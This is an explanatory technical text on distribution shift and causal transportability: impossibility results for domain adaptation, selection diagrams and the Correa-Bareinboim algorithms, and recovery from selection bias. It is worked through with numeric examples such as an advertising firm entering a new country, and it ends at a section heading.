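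Garg and colleagues give a continuous version. The source inputs are a mixture of two normal distributions, one for each class, and the target inputs mix the same two in different proportions. Either label shift or covariate shift could produce this change. Garg and colleagues say that the two assumptions imply different error rates for every classifier, which is slightly too strong. If the source classes are equally common and the classifier's boundary lies halfway between the two means, symmetry makes both error rates equal to the one in the source. The error rates also match in the lung example, where a model that predicts disease whenever there is a tick misclassifies 20% of patients under either assumption. Under label shift, however, that model estimates a 20% risk for patients whose true risk is 50%.

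"Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance" (Garg et al., 2022) proposes a method for estimating a model's accuracy on unlabelled target data. The method picks a confidence threshold such that the share of source examples above it equals the model's source accuracy. It then estimates target accuracy as the share of target examples above the same threshold. On a range of image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. However, the paper concludes that no method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled data, including its own, can work for every kind of shift. Unlabelled data can therefore be quite informative about the shifts found in benchmarks, but a developer with a new target can't tell from unlabelled data alone whether the target's shift is of the same kind.

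### The impossibility theorems

Suppose the developer somehow knows that covariate shift holds. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that even this is not enough to guarantee a good classifier. In their setting, the developer has labelled examples from P, unlabelled inputs from Q and a class H of candidate classifiers. Adaptation succeeds if, with high probability, the chosen classifier's target error rate is at most slightly above that of the best classifier in H. The sample sizes may depend on how small that gap must be and how high the probability, but must work for every pair of P and Q that satisfies the assumptions. Ben-David and colleagues examine three assumptions:

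- Covariate shift.
- Similar inputs: the distance d = 2 max |P(A) − Q(A)| is small, where A ranges over the sets of inputs on which two classifiers in H disagree.
- A good joint classifier: some classifier in H does well on both distributions, so that λ, the smallest possible sum of a classifier's source and target error rates, is small.

Earlier work had shown that similar inputs (small d) and a good joint classifier (small λ) are enough together, because the source and target error rates of any classifier in H differ by at most λ + d. The new theorems show that assuming covariate shift cannot replace either condition.

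The proof that covariate shift and similar inputs are not enough uses closely spaced points on a line. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target contains only the even-numbered ones. In one version of the problem all target points are labelled 1, and in the other they are all labelled 0. The classifiers in H are thresholds, which predict 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Any two of them disagree only on an interval, and every interval contains almost the same share of both distributions, so d is small. Covariate shift holds in both versions because no point occurs in both distributions, so no point can have one label in the source and another in the target. The developer sees the same data in both versions, but every target point has opposite labels in the two, so any classifier's error rates in them add up to 100%. Whatever method the developer uses,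 in one of the two versions the classifier it produces has an error rate of 50% or more at least half the time.

Covariate shift and a good joint classifier are not enough either. The proof starts from a pair of problems, which also show that reweighting can do worse than ordinary training. Let the source inputs be uniform between 0 and 1, with the label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and the label 1 everywhere else. All target inputs lie above 0.9. The classifier predicts 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it. Ordinary training puts the cut-off at 0.7, which misclassifies 10% of the source, compared with 20% for a cut-off at 1. Reweighting counts only the source examples above 0.9, which all have the label 1, so it puts the cut-off at 1. If the target labels are also 1, reweighting makes no errors and ordinary training gets every case wrong. If the target labels are 0, the results are reversed. In both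 problems λ is at most 0.2.

When the target labels are 0, covariate shift does not hold, so this pair alone would not prove the theorem. Ben-David and colleagues fix this by alternating source and target points above 0.9, as in the other proof, so that covariate shift holds whichever labels the target has.

These constructions violate overlap, which the guarantees for reweighting require. Ben-David and colleagues reply that giving the missing points a tiny probability in the source would restore overlap without changing the result. The weights would then be enormous, and a sample of any realistic size would contain none of those points. The theorems are therefore consistent with the bound of Cortes and colleagues, in which the amount of data needed depends on the second moment of the weights. For a fixed source and target with overlap, enough source data would reveal the missing labels,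 but the theorems show that no single sample size is enough for all such pairs.

The proofs also depend on labels that can flip between neighbouring points. Assuming that P(y|x) changes smoothly with x excludes such labels, but unlabelled data cannot confirm smoothness either. The theorems also do not rule out success when both d and λ are small. A developer can estimate d from unlabelled data, but not λ, because it depends on the target labels.

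Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of those examples can be unlabelled target inputs, so unlabelled data provably help once the assumptions are in place. Many neural methods use such data to learn features that have the same distribution in source and target. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, construct a case with conditional shift in which a model has matching features and low source error but still does poorly on the target. This can happen because matching the features makes d small but puts no limit on λ.

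### Which mechanism changed?

Pearl argues that observed associations do not identify the mechanism that changed. Like these proofs, his argument relies on two possible worlds that produce the same observations but need different corrections. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, a researcher wants to apply the result of a Los Angeles trial in New York. The treatment's effect depends on age, but the data contain only language proficiency, which varies with age and does not itself affect the outcome. The two cities differ in proficiency. The Los Angeles result applies unchanged if the cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers acquire the skill earlier, but it may need adjusting if the age distributions differ. Without data on age, the researcher cannot tell which is the case.

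The lung example shows that even a correct diagram may not be enough to work out how many target patients are sick. Suppose the box records a cough, which the disease causes, so the diagram is Y → X. If the process that gives people the disease has changed, 80% of the target patients are sick. If staff now record a cough more or less readily, 50% are. The diagram and the unlabelled data are the same in both cases, so the developer also has to know where to put the shift node, which marks a mechanism that may differ between source and target.

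Ben-David and colleagues' proofs don't use the concept of cause, so one need not accept any causal theory to accept that unlabelled data cannot show which assumption is true. Pearl further claims that causal knowledge supplies the missing information.

### Predicting effects and predicting causes

The direction of cause and effect can favour one assumption over another. By the principle of Schölkopf and colleagues, a mechanism does not depend on the distribution of the cause. So if the box records exposure to dust, which causes the disease, covariate shift and its answer of 0.608 are a sensible default.

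If the box records a cough, the principle supports label shift less strongly, because a change in how many people cough may come from P(y), from P(x|y) or from both. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore say that, when predicting a cause from its effect, one should first find out which of the two has changed. Unlabelled data can sometimes show this if the developer assumes a particular form for the mechanism. Suppose X is a meter reading, equal to a true value of either 0 or 10 plus normally distributed noise, so that the readings form two peaks. If the relative heights of the peaks change but their widths don't, the proportions of the two true values have changed, whereas wider peaks with the same relative heights mean that the noise has changed. Schölkopf and colleagues' methods for this, which they call "rough ideas", assume that only one of P(y) and P(x|y) has changed.

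The principle also implies that, within a single distribution, extra unlabelled inputs should not improve a model if X causes Y, because P(x) then contains no information about P(y|x). If Y causes X, extra inputs may help, for instance because they form one cluster per class. Schölkopf and colleagues checked this against published results. Unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven regression datasets that they classed as anticausal, meaning that the outcome causes some of the inputs (p = 0.016, the smallest value possible with seven datasets in the test they used). It usually made little improvement in nine causal datasets (p = 0.65). *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports similar results for language tasks.

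The results are encouraging, but the collection is small and Schölkopf and colleagues sorted the datasets by their own judgement. The results also do not test whether P(y|x) stays the same in a new population, as covariate shift requires.

Causal direction doesn't help when:

- Nobody knows the direction. In the lung example, swapping X and Y leaves the source distribution exactly the same, so the source data contain no hint of which causes which. More generally, any joint distribution of two variables fits both directions unless one restricts the form of the mechanism.
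- X and Y share an unobserved cause whose distribution has changed.
- Someone selected the data by a common effect of X and Y, in which case both P(cause) and P(effect|cause) can change.

Many models also use causes and effects together. von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog (2018), in *Semi-Generative Modelling*, consider a disease Y with risk factors C and symptoms E, connected as C → Y → E. If only the distribution of the risk factors changes, then

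Q(y|c, e) = P(y|c)P(e|y) / Σ_y′ P(y′|c)P(e|y′).

The mechanisms on the right-hand side have all stayed the same, so covariate shift holds even though some inputs are effects of Y. This is why the risk for smokers who were losing weight stayed at 57% in the smoking example when smoking became rarer. If the way the disease produces symptoms also changes, P(e|y) changes and covariate shift generally fails.

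### Does the assumption have to be causal?

Pearl and Bareinboim describe the transfer of results between populations as "a causal, not statistical notion". For prediction, however, reweighting requires only Q(y|x) = P(y|x) and overlap, and its derivation does not depend on why the equation holds. More complicated assumptions can also be stated without mentioning causes. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) allows the distribution of Y given some of the inputs, Z, to change, but assumes that the distribution of the other inputs given Y and Z stays the same. If Z is age, the disease may become more common among the old and rarer among the young, as long as sick people of any given age are as likely to have a tick as before. An analyst could defend this assumption without drawing a diagram, by showing that it held in every earlier year with labels.

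Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that covariate shift is already partly a causal assumption. Suppose that X is an effect of Y and that something outside the model changes X. At the hospital whose staff tick more readily, for example, a tick is weaker evidence of disease, so the risk for patients with a tick is 71% instead of 80%. Covariate shift fails there, and in such cases it could hold only by coincidence. Anyone who assumes covariate shift and thinks that the change acted directly on X is therefore also assuming that X is not an effect of Y.

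That argument works only for changes that act directly on X from outside. It does not cover Dockès and colleagues' tumour example, where covariate shift can hold even though Y causes X. The same invariance can hold under several diagrams, so an analyst can have good evidence for the invariance without knowing which diagram is right.

The reply therefore refutes the claim that reweighting needs a diagram. It doesn't answer Pearl's other point, that evidence for the invariance has to come from somewhere other than the source data and the unlabelled target data. A record of earlier years is one such source, but years of stable risks don't help much if the hospital redesigns its form. Someone who knows that the box records a cough, however, can see that the redesign may change P(x|y).

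### What richer data can refute

Unlabelled data can sometimes refute label shift. In the lung example, 20% of healthy patients' forms and 80% of sick patients' forms have a tick. Under label shift, the share of ticked forms in the target must lie between these two figures, so a share of 90% would refute the assumption. Covariate shift puts no restriction on Q(x), so unlabelled data alone can never refute it.

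Label shift is easier to refute with more inputs. For example, a form might have a second box that behaves like the first and is independent of it among the sick and among the healthy. If 68% of target forms have a tick in the first box, label shift implies that 80% of patients are sick, so 68% of forms must have a tick in the second box too. If only 50% do, label shift is false. Label shift also implies that 52% of forms have both ticks and 16% have neither. But matching all these figures doesn't prove label shift, because covariate shift given both boxes fits them too and implies that only 66% of patients are sick.

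With the first box alone, assuming covariate shift gave 60.8%. The two figures differ because covariate shift given one input and covariate shift given two are separate assumptions, and here they cannot both be true. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) points out that label shift still holds when a developer drops or simplifies inputs, but covariate shift may not. A developer who assumes covariate shift therefore also has to justify the choice of inputs.

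Tests for shift often take one of these assumptions for granted. Lipton and colleagues compare how often a classifier predicts each class in the source and in the target. If label shift holds and the confusion matrix is invertible, these frequencies change exactly when the frequencies of the true labels do. But when the only change is that staff tick more readily, the share of patients that the model flags rises from 50% to 68% even though the disease is no more common. They point out that their test can sometimes detect other kinds of shift too, so a positive result shows that something has changed but not what. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) concludes that nobody can predict how well a method will do on a given dataset, because these assumptions can't be verified without target labels.

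Labelled data from several environments can also refute covariate shift, at least between those environments. Suppose 30% of forms have a tick at one hospital and 70% at another, and at both the risk is 0.8 with a tick and 0.2 without. Then 63% of sick patients have a tick at the first hospital and 90% at the second, which refutes label shift between them and is consistent with covariate shift. If the risks had differed between the hospitals, covariate shift would be false. If both hospitals had ticks on 50% of forms and the same risks, both assumptions would hold and the comparison could not distinguish them.

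Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, automate this kind of comparison. They consider three causal structures, each requiring a different invariance, and measure how badly the learned features violate each invariance across labelled environments. Training then puts more weight on the invariance with the smallest violation. Their guarantee of finding the right structure assumes that it is one of the three and that the environments differ in enough ways to tell the three apart. Even if a hundred labelled hospitals all satisfy covariate shift, the next hospital may have redesigned its form, and its unlabelled records may not show whether the risks are still the same.

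## How does a causal diagram decide what carries over to a new environment?

If an analyst knows which mechanisms may have changed, a causal diagram shows which parts of the source data still apply in the target and which need measuring again. For a given diagram, algorithms can determine whether the unchanged parts and a few new measurements are enough to work out a prediction exactly, or whether no method can do so without target labels.

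### Shift nodes and selection diagrams

A shift node is a node added to a causal diagram, with an arrow to a variable whose mechanism may differ between source and target. Pearl and Bareinboim call a diagram with shift nodes a selection diagram, although "selection" here does not refer to how individuals entered a sample. To draw one, an analyst starts from the causal diagram that source and target share, then adds a shift node for each variable if the function that sets its value, or the distribution of its noise, may be different in the target. In the lung disease example, the disease gets a shift node if it may be more common at the target hospital, and the tick gets one if staff there may tick the box more readily.

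Adding a shift node to a variable is a weak assumption, because it only allows the variable's mechanism to differ between the source and the target. Leaving one out is a strong assumption, because it requires the mechanism to be the same in both. An unnecessary node may leave the analyst without an answer but won't lead to a wrong one, whereas omitting a necessary node may. If every variable has a shift node, the source data are of no use and the analyst has to estimate everything from target data.

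A quantity is transportable if the available data and the stated causal diagram determine its value in the target, meaning that every model that fits both gives the same value. The quantity can be a prediction, such as Q(y|x), or the effect of an intervention. For predictions, the available data are usually the full source distribution and the target distribution of some of the variables.

### An advertising firm enters a new country

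Correa and Bareinboim (2019), in *From Statistical Transportability to Estimating the Effect of Stochastic Interventions*, use the example of an internet firm that records each user's age W, the ad format X that it showed the user, and whether the user bought the product, Y. Age affects both which format the firm shows and how likely the user is to buy. The diagram has three arrows:

W → X, W → Y, X → Y.

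The firm is about to enter a new country and wants to predict sales there from the ad format, so it needs Q(y|x). Suppose that W = 1 means an older user and X = 1 means a video ad, and that the figures at home are

- P(W=1) = 0.5
- P(X=1|W=1) = 0.8 and P(X=1|W=0) = 0.2
- P(Y=1|X=1,W=1) = 0.3 and P(Y=1|X=1,W=0) = 0.1.

Older users make up 80% of the people who see the video, so the share of viewers who buy is P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26.

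To find the figure for the new country, the firm can write Q(y|x) in terms of the three mechanisms:

1. Q(y|x) = Σ_w Q(y|x,w) Q(w|x), which averages over the ages of the people who see format x.
2. Q(w|x) = Q(x|w)Q(w) / Σ_w′ Q(x|w′)Q(w′), by Bayes' rule.
3. Therefore Q(y|x) = Σ_w Q(y|x,w) Q(x|w) Q(w) / Σ_w Q(x|w) Q(w).

These steps use only algebra, and the next one uses the diagram. No two variables in the diagram share an unobserved cause, so Q(w) depends only on the mechanism for age, Q(x|w) only on the ad policy and Q(y|x,w) only on buying behaviour. If a mechanism has no shift node, the firm can replace Q with P in the corresponding term.

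Suppose that only the age distribution differs, so the only shift node points at W. Then

Q(y|x) = Σ_w P(y|x,w) P(x|w) Q(w) / Σ_w P(x|w) Q(w).

The only thing that the firm needs from the new country is Q(w), which it can get from a census before it has shown a single ad there. If 20% of the new users are older,

Q(Y=1|X=1) = (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.064/0.32 = 0.20.

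Older users are now only half of the people who see the video, and they are the ones who buy more.

If instead only the ad policy differs, the shift node points at X and

Q(y|x) = Σ_w P(y|x,w) Q(x|w) P(w) / Σ_w Q(x|w) P(w).

The firm now needs Q(x|w), the new policy. If it sets the policy itself, it already knows this and needs no data from the new country at all. Suppose it reverses the policy and shows the video to 20% of older users and 80% of younger ones. Then

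Q(Y=1|X=1) = (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.07/0.5 = 0.14.

If both the ages and the policy change in these ways, the firm needs Q(w) and Q(x|w), and the answer is 0.11.

The last possibility is that buying behaviour differs, for instance because people in the new country are less wealthy. The shift node then points at Y, and the unknown factor is Q(y|x,w). Census data and records of which ads people saw can't determine it. With the same ages and ads, the answer is 0.13 if the new users buy half as often as users of the same age at home, and 0.26 if they buy just as often. The firm therefore has to collect sales records in the new country. Correa and Bareinboim say that this usually means measuring all three variables there, but for this query it is enough to record which ad format each user saw and whether they bought the product, because the firm can then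 count how many viewers of the video bought it.

### Which variables the weights must include

A firm that assumes covariate shift for the input X would weight its home records by Q(x)/P(x). When the ages change, 32% of the new users see the video instead of 50%, so every home record of a video viewer gets a weight of 0.64. Because these weights are equal, the estimated share of buyers among video viewers stays at 0.26, but the true share is 0.20. When the firm reverses its policy, half of the users still see the video, so all the weights are 1 and data on X alone show no shift, but the true share has fallen to 0.14. In both cases, users of a given age respond to the ads as they did at home.

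Weights that include age give the right answer. Under the reversed policy, an older viewer's record gets a weight of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and a younger viewer's record a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4. The weighted share of buyers among viewers is

(0.4 × 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 4) = 0.14.

This works because the covariate shift assumption holds given X and W together, but not given X alone. The firm could also use age as a model input, and then P(y|x,w) would need no correction in either case.

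So the example does not count against reweighting itself. The diagram gives the firm a reason to include age in the weights even if the final model uses only the ad format. It also reduces the data the firm has to collect. Weights on X and W require the joint distribution Q(x,w), but a firm that trusts the diagram needs only Q(w) when the ages differ and only Q(x|w) when the policy differs.

Skipping this reasoning and including every available variable can produce a model that fails in the new environment. In the smoking example, the wider screening did not affect a model that used only smoking, but a model that also used weight loss gave wrong predictions.

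### Transporting effects

The firm might also ask what would happen if it showed the video to everyone. This is the effect of an intervention. The notation do(x) means that someone sets X to the value x, whatever would otherwise have determined it. Since W is the only common cause of X and Y,

Q(y|do(x)) = Σ_w Q(y|x,w) Q(w).

The factor for the ad policy drops out because the intervention replaces the policy. At home the effect is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.20. This is lower than the 0.26 among actual viewers because the firm currently aims the video at users who buy more.

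| What differs in the new country | Share of buyers among people who see the video | Share of buyers if everyone saw the video | Target data needed for the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.26 | 0.20 | None |
| 20% of users are older | 0.20 | 0.14 | Ages |
| The firm reverses the ad policy | 0.14 | 0.20 | The new policy |
| Buying behaviour | Unknown | Unknown | Sales records |

The reversed policy changes the prediction but not the effect. Pearl and Bareinboim prove more generally that an analyst estimating the effect of X can ignore a shift node that points at X. A prediction and an effect can therefore need different target data under the same diagram and the same change.

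Much of the theory concerns effects that researchers have measured in an experiment in the source and want to apply in a target where they can only observe. Here the diagram also determines which distribution to use as weights. In one of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, a trial measures the effect of a drug X on heart disease Y, and the drug works partly by lowering cholesterol Z. Later, the way people's cholesterol responds to the drug changes, so there is a shift node on Z. If the drug and cholesterol share no unobserved cause, and neither do cholesterol and heart disease, then

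Q(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x),z) Q(z|x).

The risk in the new population is an average of P(y|do(x),z), from the trial, weighted by Q(z|x), from ordinary records of the new population. The familiar adjustment, which weights by Q(z), is wrong here because the drug affects Z. Suppose that in the trial 10% of patients on the drug with high cholesterol developed heart disease and 2% of those with low cholesterol did. In the new population half of the people take the drug, and cholesterol is high in 20% of those who take it and 60% of those who don't. The correct risk on the drug is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. Weighting by the overall share with high cholesterol, 40%, gives 5.2%.

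### How the algorithm splits a query

The three variables of the advertising example have no unobserved common causes, so each conditional distribution belongs to one mechanism. Real diagrams usually contain two-headed arrows, and then a single conditional distribution can mix several mechanisms. Correa and Bareinboim give an algorithm that handles such diagrams. Here is a simplified version of one of their graphs, with invented meanings for the variables:

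region R → ad X → sale Y ← discount D, with R ↔ X.

The two-headed arrow stands for something unrecorded, such as the local marketing budget, that affects both which region a user comes from in the data and which ad the user sees. The query is again Q(y|x). The algorithm proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It writes the query as a ratio, Q(y|x) = Q(x,y)/Q(x).
2. It drops every variable that is neither in the query nor a direct or indirect cause of a variable in the query. A review that a customer writes after the sale would go at this point.
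3. It groups the remaining variables. Two variables belong together if an unobserved cause links them, or if one of them affects the other and does not appear in the query. This gives the groups {R, X} and {D, Y}, so Q(x,y) = [Σ_r Q(r,x)] × [Σ_d Q(y|x,d)Q(d)].
4. It cancels whatever appears in both the top and the bottom of the ratio. Since Q(x) = Σ_r Q(r,x), only Σ_d Q(y|x,d)Q(d) is left.
5. It looks for shift nodes on the variables of each remaining factor. If there are none, the factor is the same in the source and the target, and the algorithm tries to compute it from the source data. Otherwise it has to get the factor from the target data. If the target data include D, it can treat Q(d) and Q(y|x,d) separately.
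6. If it cannot get some factor from either place, it reports failure.

In this graph, a shift node on the region or the ad doesn't matter, because their factor cancels. If there is a shift node on the discount, the firm has to measure discounts in the new country, even though they do not appear in the query. Correa and Bareinboim point out that this is surprising. The firm could easily spend its budget measuring regions, which differ visibly between the countries but don't affect the answer.

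Q(y|x) may not carry over even if Y has no shift node. Suppose the firm in the original example had never recorded ages. Age would then be an unobserved cause of both X and Y, and the diagram would be X → Y with X ↔ Y. Step 3 puts X and Y in a single group, so if the ad policy may have changed, the whole factor contains a shift node. The algorithm then fails unless it has sales data from the new country, even though buying behaviour has not changed.

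Correa and Bareinboim also allow a variable to have different direct causes in the target, for example if the new ad policy depends on the user's income. The analyst then draws a separate diagram for the target and puts a shift node on that variable. But if an arrow reverses direction between source and target, a single diagram may be unable to represent both without a loop, and Pearl and Bareinboim do not address such cases.

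### What "sound and complete" means

Correa and Bareinboim prove that their algorithm is sound, meaning that every formula it returns is correct in every model that fits the diagram, and complete, meaning that it returns a formula whenever a correct one exists. Q(y|x) is therefore transportable if and only if the algorithm returns a formula. If the algorithm were sound but not complete, a failure might only mean that it had missed a correct formula.

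When a complete algorithm fails, there are two models that agree with the diagram and all the available data but disagree on the answer. For the firm without ages, one model has the firm use its home policy in the new country, and the other has it reverse that policy. Both models fit the diagram and the home records, and in both, half of the new users see the video. But the share of viewers who buy is 0.26 in one model and 0.14 in the other. Because the available data are identical, any formula gives the same number for both models and must be wrong for at least one.

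Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, construct such a pair for effects, in a case where the source data even include an experiment. A treatment X and an outcome Y share an unobserved cause U, and there is a shift node on Y. Think of U as a trait that half of the people have, and suppose that people take the treatment exactly when they have the trait. In the source, the outcome occurs exactly when treatment and trait do not match. It therefore never occurs in ordinary records, but it occurs in half of the people when an experimenter assigns the treatment. In the target, the ordinary records show the outcome in everyone. Two rules explain this:

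- The outcome now occurs exactly when treatment and trait match.
- The outcome now occurs in everyone, whatever their treatment and trait.

If the whole target population received the treatment, the outcome would occur in half of the people under one rule and in everyone under the other. More records of the same kind could not distinguish between the two rules.

Bareinboim and Pearl also describe the general obstacle, which they call an s-hedge. Roughly, it is a group of variables linked by unobserved common causes. The group includes a treatment variable and leads to the outcome, and it has a shift node somewhere other than on the treatment. The effect is transportable if and only if the diagram contains no s-hedge. The shift node can be on a variable earlier in the group than the outcome Y, so checking only the mechanism for Y can lead to the wrong conclusion.

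When the algorithm fails, combining the datasets is infeasible "regardless of the sample size" (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2016, *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*). A different kind of data or a further assumption can help. Completeness means that if the algorithm finds no answer, none exists unless the analyst strengthens the assumptions (Hünermund and Bareinboim, 2019, *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics*). The firm without ages could start recording them or find out what its new ad policy was. But even knowing the policy by age would be useless without home records that include age. Failure rules out only an exact answer, and the data may still confine the true value to a range.

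### From effects to new policies

In 2011, Pearl and Bareinboim introduced selection diagrams and reduced the question of whether an effect is transportable to a problem in the do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). To show that an effect is transportable, one has to rewrite it so that no term contains both an intervention and a shift node. Terms without a shift node can come from experiments in the source, and terms without an intervention can come from observations in the target. The 2011 paper did not say how to find the right sequence of rules. It gave a recursive procedure, but Bareinboim and Pearl note that it misses some transportable effects.

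In 2012 Bareinboim and Pearl proved that the condition was necessary as well as sufficient for transporting causal effects, and in 2013 they published the general algorithm. They also proved that the do-calculus is complete for this task, so if its rules cannot transport an effect, no other method can. Later work extended the results to several source populations with only a limited set of experiments in each. In their 2016 survey, Bareinboim and Pearl report that several sources together can sometimes determine an effect that none of them determines alone.

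The 2011 paper had defined the problem for predictions such as Q(y|x), the focus of most machine learning, but nobody had a complete solution until Correa and Bareinboim's algorithm in 2019. They also showed that predicting the result of a new policy is another form of the same problem. A firm that wants to know how a new ad policy would work in its current market can treat the future as a target environment with a shift node on X. This led them to correct an earlier belief, which they trace to Pearl's textbook on causality. In a two-step treatment plan, the effect of fixing both treatments in advance could be computed from observational data, but they proved that the effect can't be computed from such data when the second treatment depends on another measurement.

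*General Transportability of Soft Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2020) combined these lines of work. A soft intervention, such as a new ad policy or treatment protocol, changes how a variable responds to others instead of fixing its value. In the paper's medical example, patients receive a first treatment, may develop a secondary condition, and then receive a second treatment. A hospital wants to know how a new protocol would affect survival, and it has trials from two other hospitals that tested their own protocols. The mechanism for survival may differ at hospital A, and the mechanism for the secondary condition may differ at hospital B. Because neither trial is enough alone, the solution takes the mechanism for the secondary condition from hospital A, the mechanism for survival from hospital B, and the treatment probabilities from the new protocol.

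The 2020 algorithm goes through the factors of the query and looks for a dataset that can supply each one. A dataset cannot supply a factor in any of three situations:

- A mechanism in the factor may be different in that population.
- The experimenters replaced a mechanism in the factor with one of their own.
- Unobserved causes tie the factor to other variables so closely that the data cannot separate it from them.

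If every dataset fails for the same factor, the effect of the new protocol cannot be computed. This algorithm is also complete and fast enough to run on large diagrams.

### What the guarantee depends on

The algorithms take distributions as input, not samples, so they don't account for sample size. Under the reversed ad policy, the weights on age and format have a second moment of 3.25, so 10,000 home records have an effective sample size of about 3,100. If the home policy had shown the video to 99% of older users and 1% of younger ones, and the firm then reversed it, the diagram and formula would be the same, but the effective sample size of 10,000 records would be only about 100.

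Correa and Bareinboim also assume positivity, meaning that every combination of values of the observed variables has positive probability, which guarantees overlap. The algorithm uses only the graph, so it would return a formula containing P(Y=1|X=1,W=0) even if the firm had never shown the video to younger users at home. Someone has to check for such gaps separately.

The results are non-parametric, meaning they assume nothing about the form of the mechanisms. Pearl and Bareinboim describe this as a worst-case analysis, because any variable might change the strength of any other variable's effect. Stronger assumptions can sometimes allow more to be transported. For example, the firm might assume that users in the new country buy at some fixed fraction of the home rate, the same for every age and format. If it also knew the age distribution and ad policy there, it could calculate this fraction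 from the total number of sales and users, and then the sales rate for each format and age. Without that assumption, total sales do not determine the separate rates. A result of "not transportable" therefore applies only when the analyst assumes nothing beyond the diagram.

The most serious limit is that every conclusion depends on the assumed diagram, and Pearl and Bareinboim themselves warn that a wrong diagram can fit the data as well as the right one. In their example of Los Angeles and New York, every distribution that fits the diagram in which the measured variable is language proficiency also fits the one in which it is age, yet the two diagrams require different formulas.

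The same thing could happen to the advertising firm. Suppose its "age" field W actually records whether a user has switched on large type. At home, all older users do this and no younger users do, so the home data are unchanged. In the new country, half of the users are older, as at home, but only 40% of them use large type. The firm sees Q(W=1) = 0.2, concludes that the new users are younger, and applies the formula for a change in ages, which gives 0.20. The true figure is 0.24, because many of the users without large type are older and buy at the higher rate. In the correct diagram, true age is an unobserved cause of both W and Y, and there is a shift node on W. Given this diagram, the algorithm would have reported that the prediction is not transportable without sales data. It instead returns a formula based on the wrong diagram, and the firm cannot detect the mistake from the home records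 or the new users' settings and ads.

Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that a selection diagram requires more knowledge than an ordinary causal diagram, since the analyst has to know where two populations differ as well as how each one works. They argue that the alternative is to leave the same assumptions unstated. Researchers, they write, prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". This is a fair argument for drawing the diagram, because critics can then object to something specific, such as the missing shift node on W → Y or the claim that W is really age. But neither this argument nor a proof of completeness is evidence that the diagram is right.

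The firm can use data to check whether it was right to omit some of the shift nodes. If its diagram is otherwise correct, it can compare Q(w) with P(w) to test whether the age distribution has changed, and Q(x|w) with P(x|w) to test whether the ad policy has. Neither comparison requires sales data. To check whether it was right to omit the shift node on Y, the firm needs sales records from the new country, because only those can show whether people there buy as they do at home.

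## When can bias from selective sampling be removed?

Training data often come from the target population, but some members are more likely to be included than others. For instance, a bank learns who defaults only from the applicants it lent to. In a study of a job-training programme, people with higher incomes may report their earnings more often. If inclusion is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same model inputs, the sample shows the correct risks for the whole population. Otherwise, the developer needs information from outside the sample.

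### The selection variable

The selection variable S equals 1 for members of the population who entered the sample and 0 for everyone else. The target is now the whole population, with distribution Q(x,y), and the source distribution is P(x,y) = Q(x,y|S=1). In the causal diagram, every variable that directly affects entry has an arrow into S, whereas a shift node, which marks a difference between two populations, has an arrow going out. Selection involves only one population with one set of mechanisms, and the sample covers only part of that population.

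In *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) call Q(y|x) recoverable if any two models that fit the diagram and produce the same selected data have the same Q(y|x). They prove that Q(y|x) is recoverable from selected data alone if and only if Y is independent of S given X in the diagram.

To check this condition, an analyst traces every path between Y and S, whichever way its arrows point. X blocks a path that runs through it, unless both of the path's arrows at X point into X. A path is also blocked if two of its arrows point into the same variable other than X and that variable does not affect X. The condition holds if every path is blocked.

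| Diagram | Example | Recoverable from the sample alone? |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y, X → S | A bank decides whom to lend to from recorded income alone | Yes |
| X → Y → S | People with high earnings report them more often | No |
| X → Y, X → S, Y → S | Both training and earnings affect who reports | No |
| X → Y, Z → X, Z → S | Age affects who gets a treatment and who joins the study | Yes |
| The same, with W → X and W → Y | Severity also affects who gets the treatment and who recovers | No |

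The last row is the least obvious, because neither the treatment nor recovery affects who joins. Suppose doctors mostly treat people who are old or severely ill. A young patient on the treatment is then probably severely ill, so a study that recruits mainly young people has too many severe cases among its treated patients. Selecting Dockès and colleagues' tumour scans by contrast agent dose changes P(y|x) for the same reason.

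### Why the condition is exact

One direction of the proof takes a single line:

Q(y|x) = Q(y|x, S=1) = P(y|x).

The first equality follows from the independence, and the second from the definition of P. Both also require overlap, which here means that people with input x have some chance of entering the sample.

To prove the other direction, Bareinboim and colleagues construct two populations from a diagram with an open path between Y and S. In the first, selection depends on the outcome through that path. In the second, selection is random, and the whole population has the same distribution as the sample selected from the first. Both populations fit the diagram, because an arrow into S allows an influence but does not require one. They produce identical selected data but have different values of Q(y|x), so no method can recover Q(y|x) correctly for both from the selected data alone.

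In the simplest case, X → Y → S, let the true risk in the first population be ½ for every x. If recruiters take a share α of the people with the outcome and a share β of the people without it, the risk in the sample is α/(α + β). That is the true risk in the second population, and it differs from ½ whenever α and β differ. Most of the full proof extends this to longer paths, where Y affects S through a chain of other variables. The gap in true risk between the two constructed populations shrinks as the chain gets longer but never reaches zero.

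### Selection on the outcome

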